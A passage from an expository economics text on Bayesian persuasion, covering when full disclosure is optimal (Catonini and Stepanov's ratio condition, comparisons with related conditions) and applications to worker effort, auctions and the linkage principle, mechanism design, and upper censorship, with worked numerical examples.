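The sender's ideal action is 2 in state 0 and 3 in state 1, and no message could persuade the receiver to take either. She would like him to take a higher action in both states, but she cares more about this in state 1. Revealing state 1 raises his action from 1/2 to 1. Her marginal utility falls from 5 to 4 over that range, so her utility rises by 2.25. Revealing state 0 lowers his action from 1/2 to 0. Her marginal utility rises from 3 to 4 as the action falls, so this lowers her utility by only 1.75.

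The size of the bias makes no difference to the comparison. Expanding V gives

V = −(a − ω)² + 2b(a − ω) − b².

After any message, the receiver chooses an action equal to the expected state, so the middle term averages to zero. The sender's expected payoff is then −b² minus the variance of the state remaining after the message. She cannot shift the receiver's average action in her favour with any policy, and she shares his dislike of errors, so she does best to disclose the state fully.

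If the receiver is the same but V = √a, the ratio r = 1/(2√a) falls as the action rises, so the condition fails wherever it applies. If the states are 1 and 4 with equal probability, full disclosure leads to actions 1 and 4 and gives the sender an average payoff of 1.5. If she says nothing, the receiver chooses 2.5 and she gets about 1.58. Compared with saying nothing, full disclosure lowers her payoff by 0.58 in state 1 and raises it by 0.42 in state 4.

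In these two examples, both senders always want the receiver to choose a higher action than he does, but they value an increase most at different action levels. The second sender values it most when the action is low, and disclosure makes low actions even lower.

### From two states to any message

A message may pool more than two states. The theorem follows if the sender can improve on every message that pools states with different best actions. Suppose such a message leads the receiver to choose a₀. With finitely many states, the sender can move a little probability of a state ω₁ whose best action is below a₀, and of a state ω₂ whose best action is above a₀, into a separate message. If she chooses the amounts so that their effects on his choice cancel, he still chooses a₀ after both the new message and the original one, as in the pairing argument. She then replaces the new message with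 messages that reveal ω₁ and ω₂. By the argument for two pooled states, she does not lose, and she gains if the inequality is strict.

With a continuum of states, the two-state message may have probability zero, in which case it doesn't change the sender's expected payoff. Catonini and Stepanov therefore use intervals around ω₁ and ω₂ that are short enough for U_a at a₀ to keep its sign throughout each. The sender creates one message for states near ω₁ and another for states near ω₂, and leaves everything else in a remainder. She balances the two new messages so that U_a at a₀ averages to zero across them, so the remainder still leads to a₀. The receiver's action falls after the first new message and rises after the second.

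As the intervals shrink, the sender's gain per unit of probability approaches what she would gain by revealing the state when a message leaves only ω₁ and ω₂ possible. Under the strict inequality, that limit is positive, so her gain is positive once the intervals are short enough. An optimal policy exists because the receiver's action responds continuously to his belief, and such a policy cannot include a message that she could improve in this way. She must therefore reveal everything that would change the receiver's action.

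This leaves the case in which the inequality sometimes holds with equality. Catonini and Stepanov replace V with V − γ exp(U_a) for a small γ > 0, which adds γ exp(U_a) to the ratio r. Since U_a is higher at (ω₂,a₂) than at (ω₁,a₁), the weak inequality becomes strict, and full disclosure is optimal for the altered sender. It must then be optimal for the original sender too, because a policy that beat full disclosure by a fixed amount for the original sender would also beat it for the altered sender when γ is small enough, which is a contradiction.

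The proof never puts the states in order, so it covers, for example, a receiver whose best action is ω² even if the states run from −1 to 1, where his action first falls and then rises as the state increases. Catonini and Stepanov did not yet have the splitting argument in their earlier conference presentation, *On the Optimality of Transparency* (2022), and relied on *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) for the claim that two-state messages are enough.

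Catonini and Stepanov mainly add a condition that one can check on U and V. Doing without single crossing is a smaller advance than it may seem, because the pairing argument does not need a monotone best action either, and strict concavity already guarantees the single peak that it does need. The castle example also falls outside their theorem, because its plans of attack are not numbers and so the receiver's utility cannot be concave in them.

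### The version in derivatives

Some applications are easier to handle with a stronger condition, which drops the requirement that U_a change sign:

r(ω₁,a₁) ≤ r(ω₂,a₂) whenever a₁ < a₂ and U_a(ω₁,a₁) < U_a(ω₂,a₂).

This condition is stronger because it compares more pairs of points. The main theorem in Catonini and Stepanov's 2022 presentation used it with a strict inequality. Its advantage is that one can test it locally, by checking whether r ever falls in a direction in which the action and U_a both rise.

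Let the state change with the action at the rate s = dω/da. Differentiating r = −V_a/U_aa shows that r does not fall if

(V_a U_aaa − V_aa U_aa) + s (V_a U_aaω − V_aω U_aa) ≥ 0.

The receiver's marginal utility rises if U_aa + s U_aω > 0. Suppose that U_aω is positive, so that action and state are complements for the receiver, meaning that a higher state makes him want a higher action. His marginal utility then rises for every s above −U_aa/U_aω. For r not to fall at any such s, the inequality has to hold both when s is very large and when s is close to its lower limit. These two requirements are

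V_a U_aaω ≥ V_aω U_aa,

V_a (U_aaa U_aω − U_aaω U_aa) ≥ U_aa (V_aa U_aω − V_aω U_aa).

The first inequality means that r does not fall as the state rises with the action held fixed. The second means that r does not fall as the action rises and the state adjusts to keep U_a constant. If U_aω is negative, so that action and state are substitutes for the receiver, both inequalities are reversed. If U_aω is zero, the action and U_a cannot rise together, so neither inequality needs to be checked. The sender with a constant bias satisfies both, since the first is 0 ≥ −2 and the second is 0 ≥ 0.

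In the 2023 working paper, Catonini and Stepanov present these local inequalities as equivalent to the stronger condition. The equivalence holds if U_aω has the same sign everywhere, but it can fail if the sign changes. Suppose U = −(a − ω²)²/2, so the receiver's best action is ω², and the sender gets 9ω²a in negative states and ω²a/4 in positive ones. The inequalities for substitutes hold at every negative state, and those for complements hold at every positive state. Yet if the states −1 and 2 are equally likely, full disclosure gives the sender an average of 6.5 and silence gives her 12.5.

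The main condition fails here because r is 9 in state −1 and 1 in state 2. The local inequalities don't rule this out because they never compare a negative state with a positive one. The example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but the version in derivatives is reliable only when action and state are complements for the receiver throughout, or substitutes throughout.

### How it compares with other conditions

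Suppose the receiver's action equals the expected state, the states fill an interval, and the sender cares only about the action. Then the ratio r is V′(a). For any two actions a₁ < a₂ inside the interval, there is a state below a₁ and another above a₂, so the theorem's condition requires V′(a₁) ≤ V′(a₂) for every such pair. This means V must be convex, which is both necessary and sufficient for full disclosure to be optimal in this setting.

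A more general setting keeps the same receiver but lets the sender care about the state as well. Kolotilin and colleagues call it the linear receiver case. In 2022 they showed that full disclosure is then optimal if V is convex in the action and supermodular, which means that V_a rises with the action and also with the state. Under these two requirements, if a₁ < a₂ and ω₁ < ω₂, then

V_a(ω₁,a₁) ≤ V_a(ω₁,a₂) ≤ V_a(ω₂,a₂),

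so the condition of Catonini and Stepanov holds as well. But theirs requires V_a to rise only when the action goes up and the state goes up by more, from below the action to above it. The sender with a constant bias shows the difference. Her utility is concave in the action, so she fails the requirement of convexity. She passes the weaker condition because, in every comparison that it makes, the state rises by more than the action does.

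Kolotilin and colleagues have since weakened their own condition. In *Persuasion and Matching*, they still require V to be convex in the action, but they replace supermodularity with the requirement that

V(ω₁,ω₂) + V(ω₂,ω₁) ≤ V(ω₁,ω₁) + V(ω₂,ω₂) for all states ω₁ and ω₂.

The right side is the sender's total payoff when the action matches the state in both states, and the left side is her total when the two actions are swapped. This newer condition still excludes the constant bias, but it covers some cases that Catonini and Stepanov's condition misses. Suppose that the only states are 0 and 1, that U = −(a − ω)²/2, and that the sender gets a in state 0 and a² in state 1. Both functions are convex, and matched and swapped actions give the same total, 1. If q is the probability of state 1, full disclosure is worth q to her, and pooling is worth

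(1 − q)q + q·q² = q − q²(1 − q),

which is less whenever the receiver is unsure. But r is 1 in state 0 and 2a in state 1, so Catonini and Stepanov's condition fails when a₂ is below 1/2. For this receiver, then, neither condition implies the other.

That affects how to read Catonini and Stepanov's claim to have a weaker condition. Their 2023 abstract called it weaker than the recent ones for a receiver whose reaction is linear in the expected state. The published abstract, which appeared online in 2025 and in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in the summer of 2026, calls it weaker than the conditions in the literature "for some specific settings". It is weaker than the 2022 condition but not weaker than the newer one.

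The published abstract also omits a sentence about principal–agent models, in which an informed principal decides what to tell an agent who then chooses how hard to work. These models were the only subject of the paper's original version, *A case for transparency in principal-agent relationships* (Catonini and Stepanov, 2022). Otherwise, the two abstracts describe the same result.

*Monotone Persuasion* (Mensch, 2021) instead places its conditions for full disclosure on the receiver's utility together with a transformed version of the sender's, called virtual utility. The transformation accounts for the constraint that the receiver must be willing to take the action the sender intends. Virtual utility resembles the virtual value of auction theory, which adjusts a buyer's valuation for the cost of getting him to reveal it. It is also loosely similar to the expression V + κU_a in the dual problem,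 where κ is the multiplier on the same constraint.

Mensch focuses on whether complementarities between action and state point in the same direction for both parties. Catonini and Stepanov consider his condition insightful but hard to apply, because one must first derive the virtual utility.

Complementarity also affects how easily the paper's own condition is satisfied. If action and state are complements for the receiver, then a₁ < a₂ and U_a(ω₁,a₁) < U_a(ω₂,a₂) together imply ω₁ < ω₂. The condition is then easier to satisfy if action and state are also complements for the sender, because the higher state raises V_a at the second point, and harder if they are substitutes for her. If they are substitutes for the receiver, the same inequalities imply ω₁ > ω₂, so both effects are reversed.

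Yet complementarity for both parties does not guarantee that full disclosure is optimal. If ωa/100 is added to the sender's payoff in the example with V = √a and equally likely states 1 and 4, she values a higher action more in the higher state. But silence still gives her a higher expected payoff, about 1.64 compared with 1.59 for full disclosure.

### What the theorem leaves undecided

Full disclosure may still be optimal for a sender who fails the condition, because the condition can fail at a few points while the relevant averages of r still favour disclosure. In the example where the sender gets a in state 0 and a² in state 1, suppose the receiver chooses a₀ after a pooling message. The average of r is 1 between a₀ and 0 in state 0, and 1 + a₀ between a₀ and 1 in state 1. The second average is always higher, even though r starts below 1 in state 1 whenever a₀ is less than 1/2.

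Sometimes the condition fails only because of the way one has written the receiver's utility. If we multiply U_a by a positive function of the action, his expected marginal utility is still zero at the same action for every belief. He behaves exactly as before, so the sender's problem is the same, but the ratio r changes. In the example, replace U_a = ω − a with

U_a = (1 + a)(ω − a).

The ratio becomes 1/(1 + 2a) in state 0, which is never more than 1, and 2a/(2a) in state 1, which is always 1. The condition now holds, so full disclosure is optimal by the theorem. When the condition fails, it is therefore worth trying other ways of writing U before concluding that the theorem doesn't apply.

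Kolotilin and colleagues show that their assumption of a single peak at every belief is equivalent to strict concavity, up to a rescaling of this kind. If the receiver's utility is single-peaked at every belief but not concave, one can therefore look for a rescaling that makes it concave and then check the theorem's condition.

Catonini and Stepanov also prove that full disclosure is not optimal if, for some pair of states that the prior allows, the inequality is reversed at every relevant pair of actions. Neither result covers the cases in which r(ω₂,a₂) is sometimes above r(ω₁,a₁) and sometimes below it. Whether full disclosure is optimal then depends on the averages, and checking this requires returning to the pairwise test and computing the receiver's response to each mixture.

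The theorem does not apply directly to a receiver with a yes-or-no choice, such as the judge, because he has no marginal utility to differentiate. It can apply if he has private information, such as how much evidence he needs to convict, because his cutoff can then be treated as the action.

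## In which common settings does full disclosure pay?

### Effort

Catonini and Stepanov apply their condition to an employer who privately learns the productivity ω of a worker's effort. Before learning ω, she commits to what she will tell the worker about it. He then chooses effort e, which costs him e and produces ωe^κ, with κ between 0 and 1. He keeps a fixed share of the output, and the employer gets the rest. Effort produces more when ω is high, but that alone doesn't establish that she should tell him everything, because the worker cares about what the output is worth to him, which depends on his attitude to risk.

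Each party has a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ for the worker and ρ for the employer. For a worker with income x, one more unit of money is worth x^(−γ). If γ = 0, he is risk neutral and values every unit equally. If γ = 2, doubling his income cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter.

Let the employer be risk neutral, let output be ω√e, and let ω be 1 or 8 with equal chance. The worker's first-order condition then gives

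√e = k · (E[ω^(1−γ)])^(1/(1+γ)),

where the expectation uses his belief after the message, and k depends on γ and on his share but not on the disclosure policy. The employer's expected payoff is proportional to the average of ω√e. The table leaves out the constants. They differ from row to row, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Worker's risk aversion γ | √e if he knows ω = 1 | √e if he knows ω = 8 | √e if uninformed | Employer's payoff, full disclosure | Employer's payoff, silence |
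|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 32.5 | 20.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.54 | 8.5 | 6.94 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 3.71 |

In the last row, good news makes the worker work less. When ω is eight times as high, the same effort earns him eight times the income, and a little extra effort brings in eight times as much extra money. But with γ = 2, each extra unit of money is worth 1/64 as much to him at that higher income, so the value of extra effort falls to an eighth. Disclosure therefore reduces his effort when effort is most productive. Compared with silence, disclosure raises the employer's payoff from 0.83 to 1 when ω = 1 but lowers it from 6.60 to 4 when ω = 8.

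The turning point is γ = 1, where the higher return to effort and the lower value of money cancel out. For this family of production functions, the ratio r in the general condition is, up to a positive constant,

r = (U_e + 1)^((γ−ρ)/(1−γ)) · e^((1−ρ)/(1−γ)),

where U_e is the worker's marginal utility of effort. If ρ ≤ γ < 1 or ρ ≥ γ > 1, neither exponent is negative, so r never falls when effort and U_e both rise, and full disclosure is optimal. If one party's coefficient is above 1 and the other's is below it, both exponents are negative and full disclosure is not optimal. A risk-neutral employer should therefore disclose everything to a moderately risk-averse worker, the usual textbook case, but not to one with γ above 1.

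The effect of disclosure on average effort does not determine whether the employer gains. Catonini and Stepanov show that disclosure raises average effort when γ is below 1 and lowers it when γ is above 1, whatever the employer's preferences. With the same two states and a coefficient of 2 for both parties, disclosure lowers average effort and cuts average output from 3.71 to 2.5. Output falls from 6.60 to 4 in the good state but rises from 0.83 to 1 in the bad state. The employer prefers disclosure because she cares most about the bad state. If the worker were risk-neutral, the same employer would lose from disclosure even though average effort would rise.

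Their analysis is inconclusive when ρ lies strictly between γ and 1, where full disclosure can be better or worse than silence. With a risk-neutral worker and the same two states, an employer with ρ = 0.5 gets 4.5 from full disclosure and 4.06 from silence, up to a constant. With ρ = 0.9, she gets 1.26 from full disclosure and 1.30 from silence.

Risk aversion is not the only thing that matters. When both parties are risk neutral, the worker always works harder after good news, but he may cut his effort by more after bad news. Let output be ωφ(e), where φ is increasing and concave. The employer's payoff then depends only on the expected state, and full disclosure is optimal for every prior if and only if

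φ‴(e) φ′(e) ≥ (φ″(e))²

at every relevant effort level. A power function such as √e satisfies this. The function φ(e) = e − e²/2, for effort below 1, does not. If the worker keeps half the output and ω is 4 or 8 with equal chance, he chooses 0.67 when uninformed, 0.75 after good news and 0.5 after bad news. Effort rises by 0.08 in one case and falls by 0.17 in the other, and the employer is better off saying nothing.

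Catonini and Stepanov also consider output with a part that does not depend on the state, hωe^κ + le^τ, where h and l are positive and both exponents are at most 1 (but not both equal to 1). Full disclosure is optimal if κ ≥ τ, meaning that returns to effort diminish no faster in the part that depends on the state than in the other. It is also optimal if both power terms are replaced by logarithms. These conclusions do not depend on the worker's share δ, but Catonini and Stepanov take a linear wage as given and leave open what happens when the employer chooses the wage scheme and the disclosure policy together.

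### Auctions and the linkage principle

An auctioneer often has information that bidders would like to see, such as an expert's appraisal of a painting or a geological survey of an oil tract. She wants a high price whatever the object is worth. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) showed that if she can commit to a reporting policy, she does best to publish everything. They compared this with policies that hide bad news, give only a summary or add random noise.

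In their model, several bidders compete for one object, and each has a private estimate of its value. What the object is worth to a bidder may depend on his own estimate, on his rivals' estimates and on facts that nobody in the auction knows. The main assumption is that all these variables, including the seller's information, are affiliated. Roughly, a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely. Formally, if z and z′ are two possible lists of values and f is their joint density, then

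f(z ∨ z′) f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z) f(z′),

where z ∨ z′ takes the larger number in each position and z ∧ z′ the smaller. Independent variables satisfy this with equality.

The argument is easiest to follow in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In equilibrium, each bidder bids what the object would be worth to him if his strongest rival had the same estimate. The runner-up sets the price, and his assumption is too pessimistic because the winner's estimate is higher than his. Since the seller's information is affiliated with the bidders' estimates, it is also better, on average, than the runner-up assumed. If she publishes it, he bids using the information itself, and his bid rises on average.

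For example, an oil tract might be worth 0 or 100 to whoever wins it, with equal chance. Each of two bidders gets a good or a bad estimate, which is right two times in three, independently of the other's. The tract is worth 80 on average if both estimates are good and 20 if both are bad, so bidders with good estimates bid 80 and the others bid 20. The price is 80 when both estimates are good, which happens in 5 cases out of 18, and 20 otherwise, so it averages 36.7. Since the tract is worth 50 on average, the bidders are left with an average profit of 13.3 between them. If the seller knows the value and announces it, both bid exactly that, so the average price rises to 50 and their profit disappears.

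Milgrom and Weber explain the general result by how closely the price is tied to the winner's estimate. A bidder profits from private information because a higher estimate usually raises what the object is worth to him by more than it raises the price he expects to pay. If the price also depends on other variables that are affiliated with his estimate, the expected price rises more with his estimate, so he keeps less of the gain. This is known as the linkage principle. In an ascending auction, bidders who drop out reveal their estimates to those who remain, so the principle also explains why this format earns at least as much as a second-price auction in their model.

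The seller can't do better by publishing only part of what she knows. A partial report changes the bidders' belief about her information, which amounts to multiplying the joint density by a function of her information alone, and this preserves affiliation. Revealing the rest will therefore not lower the expected price, whatever she has reported so far, so the belief test for full disclosure holds at every belief.

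Several other assumptions are at work:

- Bidders are alike, apart from their estimates, and they do not collude.
- Each estimate is a single number, and a higher one never lowers the object's value to anyone.
- Bidders are risk neutral. In second-price and ascending auctions, the disclosure result also holds with constant absolute risk aversion.
- They believe the seller's reports, perhaps because she has a reputation to protect.
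- There is no reserve price that bad news could make too high for some of them. If there is one, Milgrom and Weber show that the seller still gains by announcing her information and adjusting the reserve price so that the same bidders take part.

The linkage principle can fail when the seller offers several units, as Perry and Reny (1999) showed in *On the failure of the linkage principle in multi-unit auctions*. With a single object, the bidder who sets the price always has a lower estimate than the winner. But if bidders want more than one unit each, a bidder with a high estimate may win one unit and set the price of another with his losing second bid. He may then suppose that the other winner's estimate is higher than it is, so publishing the seller's information could lower his bid.

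Parreiras and Fang (2003), in *On the failure of the linkage principle with financially constrained bidders*, identified another exception, which can arise when bidders have limited budgets. If neither bidder for the oil tract can pay more than 60, announcing the value yields a price of 60 half of the time and zero otherwise, for an average of 30. Without an announcement, bidders with good estimates bid 60 and the others still bid 20, and the average price is 31.1. The announcement lowers the average because the budgets limit how far good news can raise the price, while bad news still lowers it to zero.

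### A seller who also designs the sale

Milgrom and Weber's seller chooses what to disclose in an auction whose format is given. *Optimal Public Information Disclosure by Mechanism Designer* (Yamashita 2016) considers a seller who first discloses information to everyone and then designs the sale in light of it. A later version of the paper (Yamashita 2018) generalises the results.

Disclosure makes the sale more flexible, because the price can vary with quality once quality is public. But it also makes buyers' incentives harder to manage. Each buyer must be willing to take part and to report his private type truthfully in every state, not just on average across the states, which is all that's needed without disclosure.

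Yamashita shows that the second effect vanishes if buyers' payoffs are linear in what they receive and pay, their types are independent of each other and of the state, and nothing restricts payments. The seller can then implement the same allocation rules whatever buyers believe about the state. (An allocation rule specifies who gets what, given the types that buyers report.) Let Π(k,ω) be her expected profit from rule k in state ω, after allowing for the profit that buyers must keep to report truthfully. Her value function is

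v(q) = the highest value of Σ q(ω) Π(k,ω) over all allocation rules k.

Each rule gives a payoff that is linear in q, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so full disclosure is optimal. After disclosure, she can still use the rule that was best before, and she may find a better one for each state.

Suppose a buyer values a good at ω + t, where ω is its quality, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and t is his private taste, uniform between 0 and 1. The good costs the seller nothing. If she discloses its quality, she charges 0.5 when quality is 0 and sells half of the time, and she charges 1 when quality is 1 and always sells. Her average revenue is 0.625. If she discloses nothing, her best price is 0.75 and her revenue is 0.5625. This result requires that she can adjust the price to what the buyer learns. Yamashita notes earlier work finding that full disclosure may not be optimal when the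 seller cannot see this information, as with a product trial. The result also concerns information about the good, not information about the buyer, which the seller could use against him when setting the price.

Yamashita's 2018 version extends the result for a single buyer to types that are affiliated with the state, provided that the buyer's valuation does not fall as the state rises. As in the linkage principle, disclosure then reduces the profit that his private information earns him. With negative correlation the result can fail. In one of Yamashita's examples, the buyer's valuation is 2 + ωt, where ω is 1 or 3 and t is 3 or 6. The state and the type are each equally likely to take either value, but high states mostly go with low types:

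| | t = 3 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | probability 1/12, valuation 5 | probability 5/12, valuation 8 |
| ω = 3 | probability 5/12, valuation 11 | probability 1/12, valuation 20 |

If the seller says nothing, both types of buyer expect the good to be worth 10. She charges 10, always sells and leaves the buyer no profit. If she reveals the state, the buyer can profit from his private type. Her best prices are then 8 and 11, and her average revenue falls to about 8.83.

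A limit on payments can also make full disclosure suboptimal. Yamashita studies the bilateral trade problem of Myerson and Satterthwaite, in which a mediator wants a seller and a buyer to trade whenever this is efficient but cannot subsidise them. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are private, and the state ω is a gain from trade added to the buyer's value. Under mild regularity conditions, full disclosure is never optimal if ω may fall on either side of the level at which trade becomes efficient for every pair of types.

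For example, suppose the cost and the buyer's basic value are each uniform between 0 and 1, and ω is 2/3 or 4/3 with equal chance. If the mediator says nothing, the buyer expects the good to be worth at least 1, and the seller's cost is never above 1. Both therefore accept a price of 1, so they always trade and the expected surplus is 1. If the mediator reveals that ω = 4/3, that price still works and the expected surplus is 4/3. If the mediator reveals that ω = 2/3, no single price is acceptable to every buyer and every seller. Always trading would give 0.667 but would need a subsidy, which the budget constraint rules out, and the best scheme without one gives about 0.638. Full disclosure therefore yields an average of about 0.985, less than the surplus of 1 under no disclosure.

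### Feedback before a conversation

Disclosure may also affect what others are willing to reveal. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026) studies a firm that decides how much to disclose about an employee's potential. The employee and his manager both see the feedback. The employee then tells the manager about a project's circumstances, which only the employee knows, and the manager decides how ambitious the employee's assignment should be.

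The employee's potential ω is either L or H, with 0 < L < H, and the circumstances c are uniform between 0 and 1. The firm wants the assignment to equal c + ω. The manager wants c + αω, with α between 0 and 2, and the employee wants c + (α + d)ω, where d is positive. All three have quadratic losses. The employee puts more weight on his potential than the manager does, perhaps because he would keep the skills he gains from a demanding project if he left.

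Let x be his expected potential after the feedback. The employee would like an assignment that exceeds the manager's choice by dx, so favourable feedback widens their disagreement and gives him more reason to exaggerate. His claims are cheap talk: they cost nothing and he can't prove them. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, he can credibly report only which of several intervals c falls in, and n intervals are possible only if 2dx·n(n − 1) < 1. Kishishita and Tsujita assume that the parties always use the largest possible number. The firm's expected loss from the manager's imperfect knowledge of c is then

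ℒ(x) = 1/(12n²) + (dx)²(n² − 1)/3.

Full disclosure is optimal if and only if, for every x between L and H,

α(2 − α)(x − L)(H − x) ≥ [(H − x)ℒ(L) + (x − L)ℒ(H)]/(H − L) − ℒ(x).

The left side is the gain from fitting the assignment to the employee's potential. The right side is how much the loss from poor communication grows when the firm reveals his potential instead of leaving the expectation at x. This condition is the belief test again, so full disclosure is either optimal for every prior or strictly suboptimal for every prior that leaves his potential uncertain.

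In one of the paper's numerical cases, L = 1/40, H = 1/10, α = 1 and d = 8/3. With feedback, an employee with low potential can report three intervals, but one with high potential can't say anything credible. If 40% of employees have high potential, every employee can report two intervals without feedback.

| Firm's expected loss | Full disclosure | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| From imperfect knowledge of the project | 0.0460 | 0.0423 |
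| From imperfect knowledge of potential | 0 | 0.0014 |
| Total | 0.0460 | 0.0437 |

The firm does better by withholding its assessment, even though with α = 1 the manager wants exactly what the firm wants. Shared aims guarantee that full disclosure is optimal when only the receiver responds to the disclosure. Here the employee also responds, and the manager depends on him for information.

Kishishita and Tsujita find that full disclosure is optimal when d is small enough, because communication then remains accurate. It is also optimal when dL is at least 1/4, because the employee can't say anything credible even if his potential is known to be low, so feedback can't make communication worse. For values of d in between, full disclosure may or may not be optimal. It is optimal, for example, when L = 1/3, H = 2/3, α = 1 and d = 1/2, even though favourable feedback reduces the number of intervals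 from two to one.

### The common feature

Where disclosure helps the sender, it makes decisions respond to the state in a way that benefits the sender. The worker puts in more effort when effort produces more, and bidders offer more when the object is worth more. But whether disclosure helps also depends on the size of the response, as the worker with quadratic output shows, and on how disclosure changes the participants' incentives. A mediator who cannot subsidise trade, or a firm whose manager relies on an employee's report, may lose more from the change in incentives than it gains from better-informed decisions.

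## What is the best policy when full disclosure is not?

If full disclosure is not optimal, the sender has to decide which states to pool and how much to pool them. She can rule out any policy that she could improve by splitting one message or merging two.

### Two states worth pooling

Catonini and Stepanov get a sufficient condition for full disclosure to be suboptimal by reversing the ranking of the ratio r = V_a/(−U_aa) in their optimality condition. Take two states ω₁ and ω₂ in the support of the prior, with the receiver's best action higher in ω₂, and suppose that

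r(ω₁,a₁) > r(ω₂,a₂) whenever a₁ < a₂ and U_a(ω₁,a₁) < 0 < U_a(ω₂,a₂).

The gain from revealing ω₂ minus the loss from revealing ω₁ is an integral of r(ω₂,a₂) − r(ω₁,a₁), which is now negative whatever the proportions of the two states, so the sender does better to pool them. If each state has probability zero, she can pool small intervals around them instead, because U_a and V_a are continuous in the state. For instance, a risk-neutral employer meets the condition if her worker is so risk averse that good news makes him work less.

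Some cases satisfy neither this condition nor the one for optimality. Suppose that the receiver's action equals the expected state m and that the sender gets

g(m) = 3m² − 2m³.

Then r is the slope of g, 6m(1 − m), which rises until m = 1/2 and falls afterwards. The optimality condition holds for two states below 1/2, and the reversed condition holds for two states above 1/2. Neither holds for the states 0 and 0.7, because r rises and then falls between them. Revealing these two states is better than pooling them in any proportion. Neither condition holds for the states 0 and 1 either, but pooling them is better than disclosure whenever the mean of the pool is between 1/2 and 1. At a mean of 3/4, for example, the sender gets 0.84 from pooling and 0.75 from disclosure.

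### Silence and upper censorship

When the sender's payoff depends only on the expected state, she does best to disclose everything if g is convex and nothing if it is concave. The function above is S-shaped, meaning convex up to some point and concave beyond it. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) prove that the best policy for such a sender is upper censorship, which reveals every state below a cutoff and pools all the states above it, for every prior with positive density on the interval of states. Upper censorship includes full disclosure, where the cutoff is at the top of the interval, and silence, where it is at the bottom. If g is not S-shaped, some prior makes upper censorship suboptimal.

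To find the cutoff, let c be a candidate and m(c) the mean of the states above it. Raising c slightly has two effects. The states at the cutoff leave the pool, so they earn g(c) instead of g(m(c)). They were also the lowest states in the pool, so its mean rises and the remaining states earn a little more. Per unit of probability that leaves the pool, the sender's payoff changes by

g(c) − g(m(c)) + g′(m(c)) [m(c) − c].

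This is zero at the best cutoff between the two extremes. On a graph, the tangent to g at the pool's mean then also meets g at the cutoff.

If the state is uniform between 0 and 1, then m(c) = (1 + c)/2. With g(m) = 3m² − 2m³ the expression simplifies to

(1 − 4c)(1 − c)²/4,

which is positive for c below 1/4 and negative for c between 1/4 and 1. The sender therefore reveals the states below 1/4 and pools the rest, at a mean of 5/8. The revealed states contribute about 0.014 to her expected payoff. The pool has probability 3/4 and earns g(5/8) ≈ 0.684, so it contributes about 0.513. Her total is about 0.526.

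This payoff fits the earlier example of a school whose students face an employer with a private hiring cost. If that cost has density 6t(1 − t), the employer hires with probability g(m).

| Policy | Share of students hired | Employer's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| Silence | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| Upper censorship at 1/4 | 0.526 | 0.127 |

The school pools students with abilities between 1/4 and 1/2 even though g is convex there. If they were its only students, it would reveal their abilities. But pooling them with better students raises the chance that a student of ability 0.4 finds a job from 35% to 68%, while lowering the chance for a student of ability 0.9 from 97% to 68%.

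The cutoff depends on how willing the employer is to hire. If every hiring cost fell by a fifth, the school would lower its cutoff from 0.25 to 0.10, because it could include more weak students in the pool and still persuade the employer. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that the sender reveals less when the receiver's outside option shrinks proportionally or by a constant, which makes him more willing to accept. She also reveals less when she becomes more risk averse.

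By contrast, concern for the receiver leads the sender to disclose more. If the school adds the employer's surplus to its own payoff, with the same weight as a hire, its cutoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.42. Upper censorship remains optimal for every prior and every weight on the receiver's surplus if and only if the density of his outside option is log-concave. In the special case of an exponential density, the sender discloses everything if her weight on his surplus exceeds the rate at which the density falls, and nothing if it is lower.

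Kolotilin and colleagues apply these results to a government that decides which media outlets to close before it learns the state. Each outlet approves of the government if the state is above the outlet's own standard and criticises it otherwise. The government implements upper censorship by closing every outlet whose standard is above the cutoff. Citizens learn the exact state when it is low but cannot tell a mediocre government from an excellent one. The model implies more censorship when citizens already favour the government, since a pool with a lower average can then still win their support.

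### Checking a policy with prices

The calculation above finds the best cutoff, but it does not rule out that a policy of another form does better. Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, provide a way to rule this out. They treat the sender as a consumer who owns the prior and uses it to buy posterior beliefs, while a single firm can turn precise information into vaguer information. A policy is optimal if some prices support it as a market equilibrium.

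When only the mean matters, this requires a price function λ(m) with these properties:

- λ is convex, so the firm never profits by pooling states.
- λ(m) ≥ g(m) everywhere, so no message earns more than it costs.
- λ(m) = g(m) at every mean that the policy produces.
- The average price of the states in each pool equals the price of the pool's mean, so the firm breaks even on the pools that the sender buys.

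The first two properties give E[g(m)] ≤ E[λ(m)] ≤ E[λ(ω)] for any policy, so E[λ(ω)] is again an upper bound on the sender's expected payoff. The other two properties ensure that the candidate policy reaches this bound.

In the school example, the price function follows g up to the cutoff and then continues along the tangent at 5/8:

λ(m) = 3m² − 2m³ for m below 1/4,

λ(m) = 45m/32 − 25/128 for m from 1/4 to 1.

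The pieces meet at 1/4, where the slope jumps from 9/8 to 45/32. Since the slope never falls, λ is convex. Above the cutoff,

λ(m) − g(m) = 2(m − 1/4)(m − 5/8)²,

which is never negative and is zero at the pool's mean. The price is linear over the pool, so the firm breaks even there. Averaging λ over the uniform prior gives 0.526, the payoff already found. No policy of any kind can therefore do better.

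The same construction shows why silence is not optimal. Silence produces only the mean 1/2, and the tangent there falls below g at every lower mean. At m = 0, for example, the tangent is −0.25 and g is 0. The school should therefore separate its weakest students from the pool. A cutoff of 1/2 fails because λ would jump at the cutoff and so would not be convex. The pool's mean would be 3/4, and the tangent at 3/4 has a height of 0.56 at the cutoff, where g is only 0.5. The school would gain by adding states just below 1/2 to the pool.

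### Pools with gaps

Upper censorship is a monotone policy, meaning that it either reveals a state or pools it with neighbouring states. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, observe that school grades, tiered certificates and credit ratings are also monotone. A school that gave better grades to weaker students would seem unfair, and students would manipulate the scheme.

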